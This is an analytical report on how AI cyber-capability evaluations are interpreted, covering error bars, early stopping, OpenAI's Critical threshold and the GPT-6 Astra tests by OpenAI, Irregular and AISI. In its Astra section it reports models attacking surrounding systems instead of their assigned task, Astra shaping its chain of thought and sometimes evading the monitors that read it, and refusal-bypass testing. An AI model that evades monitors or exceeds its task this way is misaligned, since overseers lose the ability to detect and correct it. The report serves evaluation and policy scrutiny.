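Intervals can be far too narrow when they ignore variation between tasks. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a suite of phone-app tasks in which difficulty varied with both the task and the state of the app. When they resampled only the runs, their 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the app states as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the tasks raised it to 95%.

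Cybersecurity researchers differ in what they resample to calculate error bars. BountyBench resamples the software projects and the flaws, while *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) resamples only the runs within each task, on the grounds that the tasks were the same in every experiment. That is reasonable for comparing set-ups on one suite, but it leaves out any uncertainty about other tasks, so the two papers' error bars measure different things.

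Even a paired comparison on identical tasks can be noisy. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a rerun of an unchanged agent on the same retail tasks three days later. The agent's average success rate didn't change, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −7 to +7 percentage points.

Resampling can't help much with cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a single task, so ten attempts at it show how much results vary between runs, but not between networks. The interval of 26% to 88% for the newer Mythos Preview reflects only chance variation on this one network. Its success rate on another company's network could easily be outside that range.

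### Stopping when the result looks striking

All these calculations assume the tester chose the number of attempts without looking at the results. Suppose instead that a tester plans up to ten attempts but stops at the first success, and that the model's true success rate is 10%. The tester will report 1 in 1 with probability 10%, 1 in 2 with probability 9%, 1 in 3 with probability 8.1%, and so on, or 0 in 10 if every attempt fails. The reported rates average about 24%, more than twice the true rate, even though every report is accurate.

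Significance tests have the same problem when the tester keeps checking the data and stops only at a striking result, because each check is another chance to get one by luck. In a simulation, *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) tested a fair coin for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. A single test would wrongly find a bias about 5% of the time, but at least one of the five did so 16.5% of the time. *ACTIS* (2026) points out that the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

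The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and publish it. A tester who wants to check the results five times can require a p-value below 0.01 at each check, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

"Anytime-valid" tests allow any number of looks. They can be understood as a series of bets against the claim that the coin is fair. If the coin is fair, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A tester can therefore stop and call the coin unfair whenever the gambler's total reaches $20, and the false-alarm rate will still be at most 5%. In the coin simulation the rate was 3.1%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also found that such a test stayed below 5% in simulated surveys with a check after every ten respondents. The drawback is that these tests usually need more data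 to confirm a real difference.

### AISI's optstop tool

Stopping early can also save time and money. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, an open-source AISI tool that determines when to stop sampling during an evaluation, based on how precise the estimate is. A surprisingly high score is not in itself a reason to stop.

The tool calculates a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, for each task and for the whole group of tasks. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough. In the main validation, the target was a width of 5 percentage points at 97% credibility. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned end. Testers need to put the tasks in random order, or the tool might stop after sampling only the easy ones.

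When successes are rare, a long run of failures can look like a precise estimate of zero. To guard against this, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%. Pilditch tested this on synthetic data in which the success rate was 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while with it the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

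In that test, however, the safeguard applied to any rate below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it. Testers looking for rare but dangerous hacking successes should probably raise the threshold.

Pilditch's main validation covered nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting ran in full, for about 2,000 trials, while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The scores at those points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

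These are large savings for small errors, but the tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, not hacking. A narrow interval can also miss the true rate. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

The tool is unlikely to shorten a ten-attempt test on a cyber range. For a model with a 30% success rate, narrowing the 97% interval to a width of 5 points would take 0.3 × 0.7 × (2 × 2.17 / 0.05)² attempts, or about 1,600 (2.17 is the multiplier for a 97% interval, as 1.96 is for a 95% one). The tool is more likely to save attempts on large suites of short tasks, where some estimates become precise long before others. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes it as one possible way to ease the institute's testing bottlenecks and suggests that evaluators try it on finished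 results before letting it stop live tests. If it works as well on hacking puzzles, AISI could use the computing time it saves for more attempts at the ranges.

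## What does "we cannot rule it out" claim?

Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of how often a model passes it, but doesn't show whether the model has reached a threshold that its developer defined in words, without test scores. OpenAI set such a threshold in April 2025, and was comparing Astra with it when it wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model.

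### The two routes to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". Ruling out Critical therefore means ruling out both abilities.

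Each of the main words needs its own evidence:

| Words in the definition | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | Working exploits for a range of unrelated products, such as browsers, servers and phones | Failures on most of a broad sample of products, after a serious effort |
| "hardened" | A successful attack on the version people use, with its usual protections on | Attacks that work only when testers switch a protection off |
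| "all severity levels" | Exploits that include the most serious kind, such as full control of a machine | Long searches that turn up only minor flaws |
| "without human intervention" | A complete record of the run that contains no technical hints | Runs that stall until an expert steps in |
| "novel strategies" | Specialists who know the field judge the plan to be new | Plans that closely follow published attacks |

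"Many" is probably the hardest to settle, because OpenAI gives no number. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, which OpenAI later cited as evidence that the model was Critical, help a lot in judging whether the "hardened" condition is met. But two products aren't obviously many, so somebody has to judge whether the same skill would work on others. By "all severity levels", OpenAI presumably means that the exploits must extend to the most severe. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that could write only the most dangerous exploits.

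A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The definition of High doesn't include Critical's terms "many" and "all severity levels", and its targets need only be reasonably hardened. A model that let criminals run far more of today's attacks could therefore be High without being Critical. OpenAI reserves Critical for a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent" that could cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

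OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

Other developers' definitions are also vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledges that there is little agreement on best practice in security. It also treats the amount of evidence needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that some companies have tried using numbers. The AI company Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early version of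 OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

### Ruling in and ruling out

One verified case of a model breaking into a fully updated phone by itself can show that it has that ability, however many times it fails later. A failure shows only that the model did not find a way in on that occasion, with the tools and budget it had. Statisticians can use a run of failures to calculate a limit on how often the model would succeed, but that limit applies only to the set-up that was tested.

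The asymmetry is weaker for Critical than for a simple ability, because a single success can't meet the requirement of "many". One success could still establish Critical by the second route, if specialists agreed that the attack was novel and complete and that the target was properly hardened.

Under its own rules, OpenAI aims to test models at their most capable settings, with the best available agent software and in versions that rarely refuse. It still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the whole point of such tests is to put an upper bound on what a model can do. The objection is fair, because if every result is only a lower bound, no result can rule anything out unless the developer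 adds an argument about what a dangerous model would have to be able to do.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) gives an argument of this kind. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set "canary thresholds", the scores a model must reach to be a candidate for High. Reaching all three is "necessary but not sufficient", so a model that misses any one of them is not High, and a model that reaches them all may or may not be.

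GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High. It treated the model as High, although the tests left out too much to establish that it was. The capture-the-flag tasks followed pre-scripted routes, another test covered only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defences or monitoring that might disrupt an attack.

Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, and OpenAI said flatly that the model did not reach High. The two models were equally good at the capture-the-flag tasks. On CVE-Bench, the web-application test that OpenAI used to measure consistency, they scored 90% and 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if it tested both models the same way, they differed by about three successes in 102 attempts. That difference could easily be due to chance. The models may have differed more clearly on the simulated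 networks. But a small change in scores can move a model from "does not reach" to "cannot rule out", even if its abilities have barely changed.

A hypothetical example shows how much a developer can learn from such tests. Suppose the developer initially gives a model a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass the tests 95% of the time, and one without it would pass 30% of the time.

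- If the model passes, the probability rises to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.27), or 26%.
- If it fails, the probability falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.63), or 0.8%.

Failing the tests is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model has it. A developer whose model passes can therefore truthfully say that it can't rule the capability out, while still thinking that the model probably lacks it.

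### Four statements that readers confuse

- **It has the capability.** The developer thinks the evidence establishes this.
- **It probably has the capability.** The developer thinks this is more likely than not, perhaps because the model has beaten one hardened product and testers have yet to try others.
- **It may have the capability.** There is some positive evidence, but the probability could be well below half.
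- **Nobody has shown that it lacks the capability.** This describes the evidence and gives no probability. It is true of any model that nobody has tested.

Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" makes the last of these claims, but in context it usually suggests a little more. OpenAI had placed earlier models at High rather than Critical, and it attributed its statement about Astra to the model's "strong enough performance". A reasonable reader could take the statement to mean "may have it", but the statement gave no basis for "probably".

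Journalists often reported a stronger claim from the list than the developer had made. On 11 August, Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) made a slightly stronger claim. A week later, the headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went as far as "has it", nearly two weeks before OpenAI did.

Developers can cause the same confusion. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks, and Sam Altman calling the model the first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Altman's simpler wording is easier to repeat, but it leaves out the uncertainty.

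The difference can also affect which rules apply. Under OpenAI's framework, its internal Safety Advisory Group has three main responses to test results, and "cannot rule out" is not one of them: it can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI starts preparing safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it requires extra protection for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. But it's unclear whether a model that only might be Critical triggers the instruction to halt development. OpenAI's pause on 7 August covered only part of the work on Astra.

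The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI was late if Astra had already reached Critical by then, but OpenAI had not yet decided whether it had.

### When precaution pays

A developer that can't settle the question still has to decide what to do. Let C be the cost of taking precautions that turn out to be needless, and H the cost of missing a real danger. H is the extra cost, after subtracting what the precautions would have cost. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, the expected cost of needless precaution is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of a missed danger is pH. Precaution pays when

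pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H).

If a missed danger would be 19 times as bad as needless precaution, then H = 19C and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A developer that puts the probability of danger at 10% should take precautions, even though it thinks there is a 90% chance they will be unnecessary. On this reading, "we cannot rule it out" means the probability is too high to ignore, given the stakes.

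The calculation assumes that the precautions work. Suppose the total harm would be 20C. Precautions that prevent all of it save 20C at a cost of C, so H is 19C and the threshold is 5%. If they prevent only half, they save 10C, so H is 9C and the threshold rises to 10%.

Real cases are much harder because nobody knows C or H. For part of C, OpenAI has reported that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and that it paused part of its training for two weeks. It has not put a dollar figure on either. C should also include the loss to defenders when safeguards block their legitimate work, which OpenAI warned could happen with Astra.

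H is even more uncertain. Suppose needless precautions would cost $1 billion and a severe attack $200 billion. If missing the danger would certainly lead to an attack, the threshold is about 0.5%. If it would lead to an attack only one time in twenty, the expected harm is $10 billion, so H is $9 billion and the threshold is 10%. A developer could defend either threshold, and the two might lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

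The developer bears much of C, while most of H falls on other people. If H is 19C but the developer counts only a tenth of H, it will not act until the probability reaches about 34%. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer.

Some precautions are also more burdensome than others. Extra monitoring is a fairly small burden and might be worthwhile at a probability of 1%, while stopping all training might not be worthwhile until the probability is much higher. A single threshold for "precaution" obscures which measures are justified at which probability.

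### An attempt to model the risk

Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and for failing to give probabilities. They propose Bayesian networks as a remedy. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which influence which. Its builders specify how likely each state of a variable is, given the states of the variables that point to it. When there is new evidence about one variable, software updates the probabilities of the rest.

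A very small network might have three variables in a chain. Say there is a 30% chance that a model can write zero-day exploits for hardened systems, a 20% chance that attackers get past its safeguards if it can, and a 10% chance of a severe attack if they do. The probability of a severe attack by this route is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. If testers then confirm the capability, the probability rises to 2%. If the developer also improves its safeguards so that attackers get past them only 5% of the time, the probability falls to 0.5%, slightly below the original 0.6%.

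Jackson and colleagues applied the approach to phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They broke the threat into measurable variables, such as the quality of AI-generated attack material. The probabilities could come from model tests, records of past attacks and experts' estimates. Each expert's estimate would count as a certain number of real observations, and that number would be larger for more confident experts.

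Their paper offers a method but no definitive threshold. They expect the first networks to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions. Phishing is probably one of the easier cases, because attackers have been doing it for decades. There are few past cases of autonomous attacks on hardened systems, so many of the numbers would have to be experts' guesses. The network would still make those guesses explicit, and anyone who disagreed with one could change it and see how much the result changed.

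### Earlier precautionary classifications

Anthropic made a similar decision on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). It released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to stop attackers from stealing the model. The model's hacking ability was not the reason for them. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards.

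Anthropic's policy at the time required it to apply stronger protections to any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold, so the burden of proof was on showing that a model was safe. The difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had was hard to follow even for interested readers. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused by it.

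OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. The company had announced on 10 December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to get earlier warning. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold for cyber attacks but had not reached the critical level. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

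Google also has a formal label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", where CCL stands for critical capability level. Google gives a model this label if it can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level, after allowing a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and its understanding of the threat. Google then applies safeguards accordingly. This is clearer than OpenAI's framework, which doesn't list such a category.

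### Objections

One objection is that the phrase is almost impossible to disprove, because a developer can always say that a better test might have found something. Vague thresholds make this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. It found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and left themselves so much discretion that outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had kept their commitments.

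But developers do sometimes withdraw the phrase. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but ruled it out after further analysis. OpenAI's February system card at least listed the three tests that a model must pass to remain a candidate for High. The objection applies more strongly to the August statement on Astra, in which OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to rule out Critical, so readers could not tell what would count as evidence against the claim.

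The phrase can also serve as advertising. OpenAI published its February warning on the day it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and potential customers could easily have read it as praise. The best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than publicity is that it accepted real burdens it could have avoided. It delayed full developer access to that model, and in August it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools because of the preliminary finding. The two-week training pause is weaker evidence, because OpenAI began it after the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra was not involved.

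The phrase may also lose its effect if developers use it often. A developer that warns whenever the probability exceeds 5% can expect about 19 in 20 of its most marginal warnings to concern models that lack the capability. Each warning may be justified, but people who see one after another come to nothing will probably stop paying attention. Google's cyber alert threshold already has this problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all met it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to move an alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This keeps the alerts useful, but it also lets the company avoid alerts that it finds inconvenient.

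Repeated warnings are more informative when the level changes. OpenAI had treated models as High for six months before it said in August that it could not rule out Critical, so readers learned something from that statement that they would not have learned from another warning about High.

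## What was said about Astra, and what did later tests find?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. In between, it made increasingly definite claims but published no test results until two days before the release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI claimed | What evidence it published | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
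| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | None, only a mention of internal evaluations over "the past few days" and expert assessments | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | "Preliminary evidence" suggested that Astra "may meet" the threshold | No test results | Kept many Astra workloads paused and its largest training run on hold |
| 1 September | It now believed that Astra met the threshold | A perfect ExploitBench score, a comparison on newer flaws, and an outline of the browser and operating-system trials | Limited access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities |
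| 3 September | Astra was its first Critical model | The system card, with details of the trials and a summary of Irregular's results | Released the model |

### Four statements in four weeks

On 7 August, OpenAI described its precautions in far more detail than its tests. It listed isolated testing environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It said automated monitors would read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) whenever the model acted as an agent, and alert security staff who could interrupt it. OpenAI also promised to give its outside testing partners recommended security controls.

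The statement did not mention a later release date. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". OpenAI confirmed the delay on 1 September.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote "may meet", which sounds stronger than "cannot rule out", but OpenAI probably didn't intend a stronger claim. In the same post, it wrote that it had determined on 7 August that Astra "may have critical cyber capabilities", so it seems to have used the two phrases interchangeably.

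The post also described two separate pauses. One was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after the Hugging Face break-in. The other resulted from the preliminary finding and applied to Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules. "A significant number" of those workloads were still on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI argued that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past the model, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and on monitoring of risky accounts. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, models could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of attempts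 and Astra in none. On 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical, OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the system card on the day of release, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Those monitors were among the main precautions of 7 August, so the precautions were probably somewhat weaker than they had sounded. However, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in the first place.

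### How the press reported the August statements

Several news stories overstated or understated OpenAI's claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* opened by reporting that OpenAI had assessed Astra's capabilities as "critical". Two paragraphs later, it gave the actual finding, that OpenAI couldn't rule this out.

On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. In its post that day, OpenAI said it had determined that Astra models "may have" the capability. Fortune omitted "may", which turned a reason for precaution into a finding. Fortune also drew on what the company told reporters, so it may have had another basis for the claim, but OpenAI didn't publish a judgement that Astra presented a Critical risk until two weeks later.

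Other stories weakened the claim. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, wrote that Astra's abilities "could approach" the threshold, although he quoted "cannot rule out" in the next sentence. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, also described OpenAI's newest models as approaching it. Both descriptions imply that the threshold had not been reached, but OpenAI warned that Astra might already have reached it.

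*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, was more careful. It referred to the cyber threat the model "potentially poses", which is vague but leaves open whether Astra had reached the threshold.

### What turned a possibility into a judgement

OpenAI said it changed its wording because of more evidence and additional evaluations. It didn't date the individual tests, so readers have to work out which ones could have led to the change.

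The perfect ExploitBench score can't have been enough, because that test involves known flaws, not zero-days. The internal version with newer flaws is more relevant, since Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. OpenAI probably finished the internal test after the first warning, because the test includes flaws disclosed in August.

The browser and operating-system trials match OpenAI's definition of Critical best and were probably what persuaded the company. Some of this work may have been among the "expert assessments" that OpenAI cited on 7 August, since Astra needed 41 hours for the browser and no more than 12 for the operating system. If so, part of what changed was OpenAI's confidence in results it already had.

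OpenAI also described the threshold more loosely in September. In its summary, a Critical model can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The formal definition, which OpenAI quoted further down, requires the model to work "without human intervention". A model that needed an expert's help twice during a long attack would fit the summary but not the definition.

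The published evidence was still weakest on the word "many". The two zero-days in V8 added little to the range of products covered, because V8 is itself part of a browser. Irregular's evaluation gave some independent evidence on other kinds of software.

### Irregular's results

Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol its FrontierCyber challenges on real systems, its CyScenarioBench simulations, and the Atomic Challenges, a set of narrower tasks in three areas.

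| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

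A difference of 52 challenges is far too large to be luck. But Astra improved most on the Easy challenges, and it still didn't solve most of the Medium and Hard ones. Its failures on the Elite challenges are hard to interpret because Irregular doesn't say in its post how many there were, and failing all of 5 would be much weaker evidence than failing all of 50.

Two of the Atomic areas are now saturated, but evasion, which broadly means getting past security tools unnoticed, is not. Astra was barely better at evasion than Sol. There are only 22 Atomic Challenges in total, but the results suggest that Astra's ability to break in had improved much more than its ability to stay hidden.

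The results on CyScenarioBench, which includes simulated monitoring, are more worrying for defenders. Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

Irregular's examples also widen the range of products that Astra is known to have broken into. Besides the database and browser-engine flaws, it found a way for a phone app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them. Astra worked out how the phone's messaging components worked, tested the attack on its own app's databases, and then used it on the target message. Nobody had given it these steps. The flaw is less serious than one that gives an attacker control of the phone, but someone could use it to delete a bank's fraud warning, for example.

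### Does Irregular contradict the Critical rating?

Irregular's finding that Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets" seems to contradict a rating that OpenAI reserves for attacks on hardened systems.

It may partly be a matter of definition. Irregular doesn't explain "fully hardened", but it seems to be a stricter standard than the "hardened" in OpenAI's framework. For example, Astra's attack on the browser engine couldn't count as a success against a fully hardened target, because Irregular had switched the sandbox off.

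Astra may also have had less time and help in Irregular's tests. OpenAI let it spend 41 hours on one browser, with the source code and up to 64 subagents. Irregular had 226 challenges to run and doesn't say in its post how long Astra could spend on each. If the limit was a few hours, Astra could have failed against a target it would have beaten in two days.

The two organisations also reported their results differently. OpenAI described two successes without saying how many targets it had tried, while Irregular reported results for its whole suite, including the failures. Both reports are consistent with a model that beats a few hardened products and fails against most others.

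OpenAI's successes outweigh Irregular's failures as evidence of whether Astra can beat at least one hardened target, provided that OpenAI described its targets accurately. The failures count for more on whether Astra can beat many such targets, because a model that could comfortably do so would probably have beaten at least one fully hardened target in Irregular's broad suite, unless it had very little time. The Critical rating was therefore defensible but not obvious on the public evidence of early September. It was still a sensible choice, given what OpenAI stood to lose by underrating the model.

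### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute published the next substantial evidence on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November and also rated it Critical. Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal.

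Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but that AISI noted it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

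Luck is a much less likely explanation for these counts than for Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones in April. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is the value of p at which p¹² = 0.025, or about 74%. For 11 in 11, it is about 72%. If the interrupted run is counted as a failure, the lower end for GPT-6 Astra is still about 62%. All three figures apply only to this network.

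GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model seems to have been cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The 5 hours 18 minutes in Constantin's headline is the time of the fastest of the 12 runs, and that run cost about $50.

Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A useful comparison would be with how long a team of human attackers takes on the same network.

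AISI was most struck by the models' methods. Both versions of Astra formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. It pointed in particular to the second of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's September summary had stressed the first, which covers zero-days in many systems. Meeting either definition is enough, so AISI's findings made the case for the rating considerably stronger in December than it had been in September, though they did not settle how many hardened products Astra can break into.

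The two Astra models also saturated the range the first time AISI used it, a result AISI describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### Safeguards, defenders and a head start

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what Astra can do without them rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access.

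Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. AISI said that the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. This matters because a typical attack lasts 15 hours, which gives a well-staffed company plenty of time to notice and disconnect the intruder. Given Irregular's evasion scores, Astra might get caught. But many companies have nobody watching overnight, and Zero Energy may be fairly realistic for them.

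The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker less to search but fewer weak points, and without real users there was nobody to trick into giving up a password. It's hard to say whether these differences made the test easier or harder overall.

AISI also made a mistake in the set-up that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They still had no login details, but they were in effect already inside the network, so the test couldn't show whether Astra could have got in from outside.

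The fault probably doesn't undermine the rest of the result. If Sol had the same extra access, as the published accounts suggest, that access wasn't enough by itself to solve the range. The Last Ones also starts the attacker inside the network, so the comparison with earlier models is still valid. But a claim that Astra broke into a hardened company from the internet would be wrong.

AISI disclosed the fault in the same report as the result. The report stated what extra access the models had, what they still lacked, and how this changed the meaning of the test. It said the next version of the range would test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already had a foothold inside it. Readers could therefore take the fault into account from the day the finding appeared. If AISI had disclosed it a month later, many people would already have repeated the stronger version of the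 finding.

### From a test result to national advice

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes in detail. The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

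Its own estimate was more modest. It called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

The NCSC then set three priorities:

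1. Take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and patch the rest within hours instead of days.
2. Remove or replace old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor.
3. Strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

The first priority concerns the step that Zero Energy didn't test, because the set-up fault let the models skip it. The advice still makes sense, because preventing a foothold becomes more valuable if a model can use one to take over a network for about $168. The test more directly supports the third priority, limiting what an intruder can do once inside.

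The NCSC acknowledged that none of these measures is new, but it treated them as more urgent. It warned that a company's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that models anyone can download would probably have comparable abilities during 2027. The second forecast is based on AISI's finding that such models trail the leading ones by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so that lag would put comparable downloadable models between January and March 2027, and companies may have less time than "during 2027" suggests.

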